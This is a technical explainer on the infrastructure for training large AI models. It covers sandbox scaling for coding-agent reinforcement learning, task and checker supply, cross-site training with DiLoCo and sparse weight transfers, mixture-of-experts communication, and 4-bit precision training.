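Start-up time matters most for short tasks. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that start-up can take up most of a short rollout, while in a long rollout the delay on each command adds up.

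### When thousands of requests arrive together

Yan and colleagues tested Sandman with 10,000 simultaneous requests for small sandboxes whose images were already on the nodes. Half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. The open-source alternative agent-sandbox, after tuning by Amazon, took 198 seconds to reach half and 547 to reach all. With its default settings, it delivered 1,124 of the 10,000.

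The difference depends partly on the configuration. In repeated tests without network protection, and with one program instead of 16 controlling agent-sandbox, Sandman still delivered the first half of the sandboxes much sooner. But it took 237–282 seconds to deliver all of them, which overlaps with agent-sandbox's 259–301 seconds.

A cluster can have plenty of free processors and still fail to start sandboxes. Amazon's default placement put as many as 65 of 1,000 new sandboxes on one node, and 254 of the 1,000 failed to get a network address at the first attempt. When Amazon spread them over more nodes, none failed. *K2-Horizon* also found that network addresses were the main limit on its sandbox system. Kubernetes, the usual software for managing containers, could not create sandboxes fast enough for Reflection on a single cluster, so Reflection divided them among many clusters in different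 cloud regions.

Other limits appear inside the node and in the software that coordinates rollouts. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that 256 environments on one node slowed each other down by competing for disk and CPU. With the paper's lightweight sandboxes, preparing 256 environments across two nodes took about as long as preparing 128 on one. K2-Horizon's first system stalled at about 1,024 simultaneous rollouts because a few processes managed all the sessions and sandboxes. Its accelerators could have handled more.

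Chen and colleagues ran into a simpler problem while training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with sandboxes rented from Modal. They tried between 96 and 960 rollouts at once. At 960, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. Going back to 96 avoided the errors but made generation inefficient. The cause was a resource limit on their account, and high concurrency was stable after Modal raised the limit. An overlooked quota can therefore hold back an expensive cluster, though this run is not evidence of a technical ceiling at 960 rollouts.

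Sandbox failures can also distort training. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass and the eighth fails only because its sandbox crashed. If the software scores the crash as zero, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and training discourages it even though it may have been good. The K2-Horizon team therefore discards the whole group of attempts when any of its sandboxes fails. Removing only the failed attempt would bias the comparison, because long attempts with many tool calls crash more often.

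### How many CPU cores does a cluster need?

At its peak, a DSec unit runs

380,000 sandboxes ÷ 30,000 cores ≈ 12.7 sandboxes per core,

with about 0.66 gigabytes of memory for each. NVIDIA assumes a much lower density for its Vera CPU rack, which it sells for this kind of work. The rack has 22,528 cores and supports more than 22,500 environments, or about one per core.

The next table applies three densities to a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with eight rollouts per accelerator, or 80,000 sandboxes. Some of Amazon's experiments with a 35-billion-weight model used eight rollouts per accelerator. Chen and colleagues had five per accelerator in the last stage of the run with Modal.

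| Basis | Sandboxes per core | Memory per sandbox | Cores for 80,000 sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSec at its peak | 12.7 | 0.66 GB | 6,300 |
| Vera rack, recommended memory | 1.0 | 8.9 GB | 80,000 |
| Sandman, 96-CPU node | 0.44 | 8.6 GB | 183,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 30, so a plan based only on the number of accelerators could be badly wrong. DSec's ratio is a peak for its own mix of tasks, many of which are light. The average sandbox in Amazon's sample used about a tenth of a core, assuming the standard reservation, so 12.7 such sandboxes would need more than one core on average, leaving no capacity for bursts. One sandbox per core leaves ample room for ordinary coding tasks. A developer that wants DSec's density has to measure its tasks first and be able to move or delay work when too many tasks become busy at once.

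Even one core per sandbox adds little to the size of a site. The 80,000 cores would fill fewer than four Vera racks, and their processors would draw at most 0.4 megawatts, compared with about 10 megawatts for the accelerators. Amazon estimates that in three of its four groups of runs, sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) calculates a rental price of $1,709 for 252 sandboxes over 70 hours, or about 10 cents per sandbox-hour.

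Sandboxes and the tests run in them can affect training time more than their cost suggests. Yan and colleagues traced which rollout the trainer was waiting for at each step. Starting the sandboxes for the attempts accounted for at most 0.9% of training time. Starting new sandboxes for grading took 4.5–6.8%, and running the tests took 8–11%, or 38% when each attempt went through two sets of tests. Keeping grading sandboxes ready cut the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but it more than doubled the reserved CPU time and did not clearly speed up training after the first step.

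### The supply of tasks and checkers

Each task needs a starting environment, an instruction and a way to check whether the agent succeeded. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build such tasks. Most put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases at $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

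Large developers can afford these prices. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that each task uses $2,400 of compute during training, so a cheap task with a faulty checker can waste more money on compute than the task itself cost.

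The interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. A developer can hire experts, but someone has to manage them and make sure that a high score means the model really solved the task. Tasks also can't be too hard or too easy. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. As a model improves, fewer of its tasks remain useful, and adding accelerators only makes this happen sooner.

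Investors are funding new suppliers. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the company's backers. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn real jobs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a supplier that simulates whole jobs.

Some faults in checkers take only minutes of sandbox time per task to find. Before training, Amazon runs each task's tests on a known correct solution, which should pass, and on unchanged code, which should fail. In a widely used set of 500 tasks, the tests for two tasks passed on unchanged code. Of the 500 known solutions, 15 passed under some conditions and failed under others, and 11 of those failed when the sandbox had no internet access. These checks can't show whether the tests would also accept a wrong solution that nobody has thought of.

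Office work often has no exact test for whether the output is right. K2-Horizon's training for such work used another language model to score the finished documents, and Reflection uses one to review some rollouts that have passed automatic checks. These judge models need their own accelerators.

DeepSeek adds to its supply of training environments by having agents build them inside DSec and save them as snapshots for later use. At the prices in the interviews, buying one task for each of the 156,000 workspaces it used in a week would cost between $31 million and $312 million. Using agents can avoid much of that expense, but DeepSeek still has to check the quality of the environments and remove any reference answers left in the files.

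## Must all the hardware be in one place?

The hardware can be spread across several sites, but ordinary pre-training is much easier in one place. It exchanges a gradient as large as the model at every step, so distant sites need either very fast dedicated links or a method that exchanges updates less often. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. The generators and sandboxes can be far from the trainer, even on another continent, because the trainer only has to send new weights after each update, and usually only 1–2% of the stored values have changed.

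### Two patterns of traffic

Suppose a developer takes the earlier example of 10,000 H100s training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and splits the chips between two sites. Each site adds up its own gradients locally, and then the two sites exchange their totals. At 2 bytes per weight, 3.2 terabytes have to travel in each direction at every step. A step takes about 9.4 seconds, so even if the software could spread the exchange over the whole step, the link would have to carry

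3.2 TB ÷ 9.4 s ≈ 340 GB/s ≈ 2.7 terabits per second

each way. With 100,000 chips and the same batch, a step takes a tenth as long and the link needs 27 terabits per second. At the other extreme, home internet connections would stretch the training of a 671-billion-weight model to 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

In reinforcement learning, the gradients stay inside the trainer, so only new weights and rollouts have to travel between sites. A batch of 512 rollouts with 33,000 tokens each is only about 135 megabytes, at 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual interval between weight transfers at a few minutes to tens of minutes, whereas pre-training exchanges gradients every few seconds or more often. Late weights also do less harm, because the generator can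 keep producing rollouts with weights that are an update or two old.

Routing replay would add about 25 gigabytes of records to a batch of this size, as in the T1 example. These records can be sent as each rollout finishes, so they don't all have to cross the link at once.

### Pre-training over dedicated links

A company with enough fibre between its sites can treat them as one cluster joined by a slower link. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo et al., 2026) reports that Google has trained Gemini across data centres.

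Optical equipment can provide this bandwidth. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre in which each wavelength carries about 830 gigabits per second, or 52 billion 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the 2.7-terabit link in the example needs four wavelengths and the 27-terabit link needs 33. One fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths, but a developer has to lay or lease it and may not use it all the time. Dai and colleagues consider dedicated networks with full bandwidth between sites impractical for this reason.

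Distance also adds a delay that better equipment cannot remove. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre. This delay hardly matters for a gradient exchange that happens once per step, but tensor parallelism adds up partial results four times per layer, or 244 times per microbatch in a model with 61 layers. Over 1,000 kilometres, the delays alone would add at least 1.2 seconds to every microbatch.

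Dai and colleagues therefore kept tensor parallelism inside each server and let only pipeline traffic cross between sites. They trained two Llama-2 models on 64 Huawei chips in three data centres, over a 120-kilometre optical network with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. Their scheduler starts extra microbatches early, so that a pipeline stage has work to do while it waits for gradients from another site. This takes more memory, because the chips must store the activations of every microbatch in progress. Compared with a standard schedule, the method cut the share of idle time by up to 79%, but the average step became only about 9% faster. This suggests idle time took up little more than a tenth of the step under the standard schedule.

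### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for a while. Google researchers introduced it in 2023. A round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the text.
2. In the inner loop, each site trains for *H* steps with an ordinary optimiser and exchanges gradients only among its own chips.
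3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. In the outer loop, the sites average their outer gradients, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights.
5. Every site loads the new shared weights and starts the next round.

The quantity that the sites exchange is

**outer gradient = average over sites of (starting weights − weights after *H* steps)**

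Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and ends the inner loop at 0.46 at one site and 0.48 at the other. It has fallen by 0.04 and 0.02, an average of 0.03, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.47. The outer optimiser also adds momentum, a share of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves further. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this approach gives much better models than plain averaging.

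Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*, which is usually between 20 and 500, according to Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. With *H* = 100, the average load in the two-site example drops from 2.7 terabits to 27 gigabits per second. In the basic method, the sites send everything at the end of the round and wait for the exchange to finish. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. It also sends 4 bits per value instead of 16, which would reduce the average load in the example to about 7 gigabits per second.

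*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Training took less than a twentieth of the time that conventional synchronisation would have needed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method required 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism.

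#### What it costs in model quality

Between exchanges, each site's weights drift to fit its own share of the text, and the average may be worse than what the sites would have reached by combining their work at every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) notes that DiLoCo changes how the model learns, and that its extra settings may take too much compute to tune on very large models. At that time, published comparisons of DiLoCo with data parallelism had only covered models with up to 1.1 billion weights.

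Newer, larger comparisons show little loss in model quality. The table gives average benchmark scores from Douillard, Rush and colleagues, who divided the chips into eight groups for DiLoCo. The sites exchanged each fragment every 24 steps.

| Model | Tokens | Test | Data parallelism | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion weights | 1 trillion | Text | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 5 billion weights | 1 trillion | Images | 58.7 | 58.8 |
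| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | Text | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | Images | 54.9 | 55.1 |

Differences this small could be due to chance. The method also matched data parallelism on a model with 9 billion weights. *MuLoCo*, a variant that uses the Muon optimiser in the inner loop, remained competitive at 15 billion.

These models are small by frontier standards. By the usual rule, training 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, about one three-hundredth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. The results make it plausible that DiLoCo would work for a frontier model, but a developer would be relying on a large extrapolation.

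The Decoupled version lets each group continue at its own pace while a central program merges whichever updates are ready. In a test on two generations of Google TPUs, merging as soon as one group was ready kept every chip busy, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more groups raised the score to 37.0 without leaving chips idle.

Heavy compression can cause errors that build up. In Reddy's simulation of a 22,000-weight network, sending 4 bits per value raised the final loss by 1.8% after 40 rounds and 86% after 640. The increase disappeared when the central copy applied the same rounded update as the sites, which kept the copies from drifting apart. Results from a network that small are weak evidence of how many bits a large language model needs, but the fix adds no traffic.

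#### The largest models so far

The largest models trained in published demonstrations have about 100 billion weights. 0G, a company that builds decentralised AI infrastructure, reports using its DiLoCoX framework to train a model with 107 billion weights over links of 1 gigabit per second. It says this needed 1/357 as much communication as an ordinary all-reduce would.

The later Orion-100B run spread its chips more widely. Its developer, Macrocosmos, used 48 A100s in five American data centres (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). Each of the three copies of the model was split across 16 chips at different locations, so activations had to cross the internet as well as updates. Compression cut each transfer between stages from 141 to 2.2 megabytes. The copies exchanged updates about every ten steps. Excluding the pauses for those exchanges, training ran at around 65% of the speed of chips in one place.

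However, Orion-100B trained on only 1.1 billion tokens before the developer stopped it to save money. The common rule of 20 tokens per weight would require 2 trillion. The run shows that the system can work at this size, but provides almost no evidence about the quality of the finished model.

Covenant-72B, from 2026, is the largest finished model of this kind in 0G's comparison, and anyone can download it. Each participant held a full copy of its 72 billion weights, which required a server with eight Nvidia B200s. Cruz argues that this excludes most volunteers, but a company with thousands of chips at each site can easily store a full copy at every site.

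### Sending new weights to a distant generator

One trillion weights at 8 bits each occupy 1 terabyte. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so sending a full copy takes 80 seconds. If the trainer can leave out 98% of the data, sending the remaining 20 gigabytes takes 1.6 seconds.

| Link speed | Full copy, 1 TB | Update, 20 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
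| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 2.7 minutes |

These are ideal times for sending one copy, and the 20 gigabytes don't include a list of which weights changed. If 2% of a trillion weights change at random, even the most compact list of their positions takes about 18 gigabytes. Sending that list with the new 8-bit values would take about 3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, or less if the values compress well.

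#### Why so few stored values change

The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, but the generator usually receives a copy rounded to BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.02, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Reinforcement learning typically uses a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, so the usual optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.000001 per update.

A weight of exactly 0.02 in the precise copy rounds to about 0.02002. It takes some 80 updates in the same direction before it rounds to the next value, 0.02014. Across many weights of this size, the share that changes at each update is therefore about

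0.000001 ÷ 0.00012 ≈ 0.8%.

Measurements agree with this rough estimate. In *NeMo-DCR* (October 2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues from NVIDIA and Aalto University found that 0.6–1.2% of values changed per step in six open models over the first five steps. The share was about 2% in later steps on two Qwen3 models. Ruan and colleagues found 1–3% in several model families, and the share stayed below 1% for most of an 800-step run.

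Sending only the changed values gives the generator the same BF16 weights as a full copy would, and the trainer's 32-bit copy keeps the small updates that rounding hides. This shortcut does not work for pre-training. Learning rates there are around a hundred times higher, so far more stored values would change at each step. The chips also exchange gradients, which are new numbers every time.

Weights stored in 8 bits may not change as rarely, because groups of them often share a scaling factor, and a change in that factor can alter many stored values at once. Jiang and colleagues leave generation with 8-bit weights to future work.

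#### Keeping the copies identical

The simplest way to keep updates small is to send the difference between each weight's old and new values, which the generator adds to its own copy. Jiang and colleagues warn that rounding can make the result slightly wrong. They count AuroraRL among the systems that work this way, although Ruan and colleagues describe its updates as bit-exact. Errors should be rare, because the subtraction is exact when the two values have the same sign and one is at most twice the other, which is true of nearly all weights after a small update. But each update builds on the last, so an error persists until that weight changes again or the generator receives a full copy of the weights.

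NeMo-DCR avoids the arithmetic by sending a mask that marks which bits to flip. A small change to a weight usually flips only a few of its 16 bits, so the mask is mostly zeros and compresses well. For a 120-billion-weight model with 3% of values changed, the update was 5.9 gigabytes, compared with 247 for the full model. Applying a mask twice would restore the old value, so after a failed transfer the system sends the complete new values. When Jiang and colleagues repeatedly shut down receivers during transfers, the model's average reward was the same as in runs with full transfers and no shutdowns.

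### Reinforcement learning across real sites

Cursor's coding model Composer 2 is the clearest example of a large production run that used hardware in several places. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training job used accelerators in three regions and CPUs in four. A partner generated rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe.

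After each training step, the trainer uploaded the compressed weight differences to ordinary cloud storage. Each generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. The differences came to "a handful of gigabytes", under 1% of the size of a full 8-bit copy. Compression and uploading ran in the background, so the trainer did not have to wait for them. As in PipelineRL, generators could also load new weights in the middle of a rollout.

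Putting sandboxes in a different region from the generator also adds a small delay. A round trip between the United States and Europe takes about a tenth of a second, which adds about five seconds to a rollout with 51 tool calls, the number reached in the GLM-5 run described earlier. This matters little if the rollout takes several minutes.

#### Avoiding repeated transfers

ByteDance's TensorHub reduces traffic in another way. Ye and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight model on 16 GPUs in one data centre and generated rollouts on 8 GPUs in another. In the baseline, each of the four copies of the model at the second site fetched about 20 gigabytes over the same 200-gigabit-per-second connection. These transfers would take about 3 seconds at full speed, but every GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a 68-second training step.

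TensorHub sent the weights between the sites only once. The first copy's two GPUs waited 2.5 seconds, and the others fetched the weights from them over the local network in 0.45 seconds. The training step fell to 60 seconds. Loading the incoming weights into ordinary memory first, while the GPUs kept working, cut the first copy's wait to 0.21 seconds. TensorHub sends full weights, so a developer could in principle combine this method with sparse updates and save more.

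#### Slower links and borrowed chips

*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates rollouts on GPUs that a company has already installed to serve customers. In a replay of one day's customer traffic, such GPUs used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. More than 95% of the model's weights stayed the same between training steps, so ROSE could send an update within 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. Training throughput was 1.3–3.3 times as high as in systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and response times for customers stayed within their limits. Much of that gain came from the extra GPUs, which would otherwise have been idle part of the time.

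AuroraRL works over still slower links. Sending a full copy of an 8-billion-weight model at 1 gigabit per second takes 128 seconds, nearly three times as long as generating the rollouts. Ruan and colleagues made the transfer 79 times smaller, which would cut the transfer time to under two seconds. With models of 4 to 14 billion weights and up to four regions, the system came within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal single site.

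The savings are also large for a model with a trillion weights. Jiang and colleagues found that transferring a full 16-bit model of this size between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes, with each server's connection limited to about 5 gigabits per second. NeMo-DCR took 150 to 300 seconds when 3–5% of values changed. Jiang and colleagues estimate this would make Kimi K2's synchronous training steps 1.4–1.5 times as fast. The trillion-weight model was synthetic, built to test transfers.

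Sparse updates save time only if the link is slow enough. With 32 training GPUs, sending everything is faster above about 200 gigabits per second, because finding and packing the changes takes longer than the transfer time it saves.

### One site or several?

Power is a strong reason to use several sites. Dai and colleagues point out that local power supply limits how far one data centre can grow, while distant ones can draw on different sources. Cloud companies may also be unable to provide enough chips in one region. Ruan and colleagues say that no single region could have hosted all of Composer 2's training. Cursor's own report stresses availability and the freedom to expand each service separately, but does not claim that one region would have been insufficient.

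How spreading out the hardware affects cost depends on the network links. Ruan and colleagues list 16 H100s from two cloud providers at $27 an hour, with a minimum rental of one hour. The same number in a cluster with a fast network costs $32 to $38 an hour, with a minimum rental of a day to a week. In their tests, the scattered chips generated 1.21–1.59 times as many tokens per dollar. Ordinary pre-training would need the fast network and an expensive link between the sites.

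DiLoCo can also use chips that are available only part of the time. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run that had twice as many chips for half of the computation. With DiLoCo, the run took 75% as long as it did without the extra chips, which is the shortest time possible. With data parallelism, it took 2% longer than without them, because adding distant chips slowed down every exchange.

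Using several sites adds links that can fail, but it can also keep one failure from stopping the whole run. Composer 2's trainer kept running through partial and complete outages of its generating and sandbox services. For pre-training, Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training spent 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Training with eight independent DiLoCo groups reached 88%. With 150,000 chips, training that could continue with fewer chips reached 88%, and DiLoCo reached 98%. These results support DiLoCo more than they support using distant sites, because a developer could get the same protection by dividing the chips into groups inside one building.

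A single site is still the safest choice for pre-training a frontier model quickly, followed by a few sites connected by dedicated fibre. DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth, but published comparisons of quality only cover models with up to 15 billion weights, and a failed frontier run would cost far more than the fibre link that DiLoCo made unnecessary.

Reinforcement learning gives a developer more freedom, because the generator's separate copies of the model can run wherever there is power. Suppose pre-training and reinforcement learning each take half of a company's chip time, and generation takes 80% of the second half, as in the earlier example. The company could move 40% of its chip time to other sites without sending gradients between sites.

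## How do sparse models, low precision and distillation change the requirements?

Each of these methods saves one resource and needs more of another. A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic per token, but the cluster must hold every expert in memory and move tokens quickly between them. Lower-precision numbers speed up multiplication, but whole training runs speed up much less than the chips' peak rates do. With distillation, the student learns more from each rollout, but the developer must first train the teachers and then run them alongside the student.

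### Sparse models need memory for every expert

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an expert is a small network of three matrices. They convert the 7,168 numbers that represent a token into 3,072 internal ones and back, which takes

3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66 million weights.

The model has 384 such experts in each of its 61 layers, and they hold about 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion weights. Each token passes through six of them per layer, or about 24 billion weights in total. Most of the other 25 billion active weights are in parts that every token uses, such as attention and the shared experts.

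The table compares V4-Pro with two dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

| | V4-Pro | Dense, 49 billion weights | Dense, 1.6 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training arithmetic per token | 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 9.6 × 10¹² FLOP |
| Memory at 16 bytes per weight | 25.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 25.6 TB |
| H100s needed to hold it | 320 | 10 | 320 |

V4-Pro therefore needs the arithmetic of the small model and the memory of the large one.

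In most layers, the router scores every expert for each token and picks the six highest, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If the router sends too many tokens to the same expert, the chip that holds it finishes late and the others wait. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, which DeepSeek also uses. After each training step, the software lowers a bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model that also handles images, describes separate biases for text and images, because the total load can be even while the load within each is not.

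### Moving tokens to their experts

Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Each layer then has four stages:

1. The router selects the experts for each token.
2. In the dispatch stage, each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the selected experts.
3. The experts process the tokens they receive.
4. In the combine stage, the results return to the chips the tokens came from.

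Dispatch and combine are all-to-all exchanges, in which every chip may send different data to every other chip. In the standard design, dispatch can't start until the attention calculation finishes, and the next layer can't start until combine finishes, so the chips can sit idle during both exchanges.

V4-Pro sends each value to the experts in 8 bits and returns it in 16, for a total of 3 bytes. The traffic for one token in the forward pass is

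7,168 × 3 bytes × 6 experts × 61 layers ≈ 7.9 megabytes.

In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, each chip handles about 9,440 tokens per step, so it sends up to 74 gigabytes in the forward pass, six times as much as in the gradient exchange. At 50 gigabytes per second, sending this data takes 1.5 seconds, about half as long as the arithmetic of the forward pass. The backward pass needs similar exchanges. Actual traffic is somewhat lower because some tokens are routed to experts on the same chip.

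#### Hiding the traffic behind the arithmetic

The exchange costs little time if it finishes before the calculation that runs alongside it. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the condition:

**arithmetic rate ÷ network bandwidth ≤ arithmetic per byte sent**

Processing one token in one expert takes 132 million FLOP and 21,504 bytes of traffic, or 6,144 FLOP per byte. One gigabyte per second of bandwidth is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. An H100 at its 8-bit peak would need 322 gigabytes per second, which NVLink can supply but the slower network between servers cannot. At 30% of its 16-bit peak, it would need only 48 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth beyond the required amount brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance rather than for ever-faster networks.

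DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chips compute one wave, the network brings in tokens for the next and returns results from earlier ones. This made general inference 1.50–1.73 times as fast as strong software that does not merge these stages, and up to 1.96 times as fast for workloads such as reinforcement learning rollouts with small batches. DeepSeek does not report the speedup for whole training runs. Running the arithmetic units, memory and network at full load together raises power draw, and chips may slow down to stay within their power limits.

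Liu and colleagues instead changed the model's connections. Their router uses the layer's input before attention processes it, so dispatch can run during attention. This raised pre-training throughput by 12.7% on AMD chips. After 200 billion tokens, the modified 16-billion-parameter model averaged 50.38 on benchmarks, compared with 50.33 for the standard version, so the change did no visible harm at that scale.

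#### Unstable routing

Experts can also make training unstable. DeepSeek found that its loss spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make those values worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the spikes from coming back. After a spike, DeepSeek now switches to a more stable mode that chooses each token's experts with slightly older weights, so the latest update does not immediately affect routing. It also caps certain values inside the experts at 10. Both measures worked, but the company does not fully understand why.

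### Numbers with 16, 8 or 4 bits

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. With fewer bits per number, a chip can multiply faster and move less data, but it must round more coarsely.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Values from 1 up to, but not including, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 8 |
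| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The only positive values in FP4 are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Software therefore divides numbers into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number.

If the largest number in a block is 0.6, the scale factor is 0.1 and the format stores 0.23 as 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the largest number is 6, the scale factor is 1 and 0.23 becomes zero. One extreme value can thus cause smaller values in the same block to be lost. Many recipes first apply a random rotation, which spreads an extreme value over its neighbours and cancels out in the multiplication.

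Gradients need extra care in rounding because small errors in the same direction add up over many steps. Stochastic rounding takes 2.3 down to 2 with 70% probability and up to 3 with 30% probability, so the results average 2.3.

#### What stays in higher precision

Training with 4-bit arithmetic can still require storing values at higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 4-bit numbers only as inputs to matrix multiplications. It kept the model's weights in 16 bits, and a second copy of the weights, the optimiser's two averages and the accumulated gradients in 32 bits. This comes to 18 bytes per weight, so the method saves no memory on the training state. As in 16-bit training, the 32-bit copy preserves small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding.

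Some layers also stay in 16 bits. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia kept the last 15% of its network in 16 bits for stability. Nvidia did the same for the projections around attention, because the model has few attention layers and those layers have to be accurate.

DeepSeek used 4-bit weights later in training and for fewer purposes. The V4 base models use FP8 throughout, and the company introduced FP4 for the expert weights only in post-training. At that stage, the software rounds the 32-bit copy of each expert weight to 4 bits, converts the result to 8 bits without further loss, and calculates with the 8-bit value. This training adapts the model to the rounded weights. Rollouts and the finished product use the 4-bit weights directly.

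This does save memory for the generator. With about 4.25 bits per expert weight and 8 bits for the rest, V4-Pro takes up roughly 0.9 terabytes, compared with 3.2 at 16 bits. One copy would fill the memory of 11 H100s instead of 40.

V4.1-Flash also stores most of its KV cache at 4-bit precision. Together with sharing between layers and other compression, this reduces the part of the cache that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token. A sequence of 32,768 tokens needs about 29 megabytes, compared with 5.4 gigabytes for the older model in the earlier example of generation. A chip can therefore generate many more long rollouts at once.

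#### How much faster a whole run gets

On Nvidia's GB300, the peak rate for 4-bit arithmetic is three times that for 8-bit, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Training speeds up by less than this because the chip also spends time on attention, normalisation and other operations that stay in higher precision.

*Quartet II* (2026) reports that 4-bit arithmetic raised the training speed of a 1.1-billion-weight model on one graphics card from 28,000 to 52,000 tokens per second, or 1.85 times the 16-bit speed. About 60% of the remaining time went to operations that 4-bit arithmetic does not affect, so the multiplications themselves must have become about three times as fast. Even if they had taken no time, training would have been only 3.1 times as fast as with 16-bit arithmetic. For models with 3.3 to 11 billion weights, the measured speed-up was 1.48–1.68, compared with a theoretical factor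 of four.

Fishman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on 4.5 trillion tokens about 20% faster than they would have in 16 bits.

#### What it does to the model

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) tested 4-bit pre-training on a long run, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Nvidia, 2026) used it for a much larger model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit training recipes. The table shows how much higher the training or validation loss was with 4-bit arithmetic than with more precise arithmetic.

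| Source | Model | Tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion weights | 10 trillion | 8-bit | under 1% for most of the run, slightly over 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | Mixture of experts, 30 billion weights | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |
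| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Large mixture of experts | checks at 5, 10 and 16 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.4% on average |

The Nemotron 3 Ultra figure comes from switching copies of the partly trained model to 16-bit precision and training them a while longer, which only approximates a full 16-bit run.

A 1% gap in loss matters because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, making up 1% takes about 22% more compute, which would cancel a 20% speed-up. Developers can recover part of the gap by finishing training in 16 bits. The 12-billion-weight model also scored about as well on benchmarks as its 8-bit counterpart. The case for 4-bit training is strongest when the speed-up is well above 20% and the gap is well below 1%.

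Short trials can miss serious problems. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit arithmetic in every layer of the 8-billion-weight model, training diverged, but only after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of layers in 16 bits prevented the divergence. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

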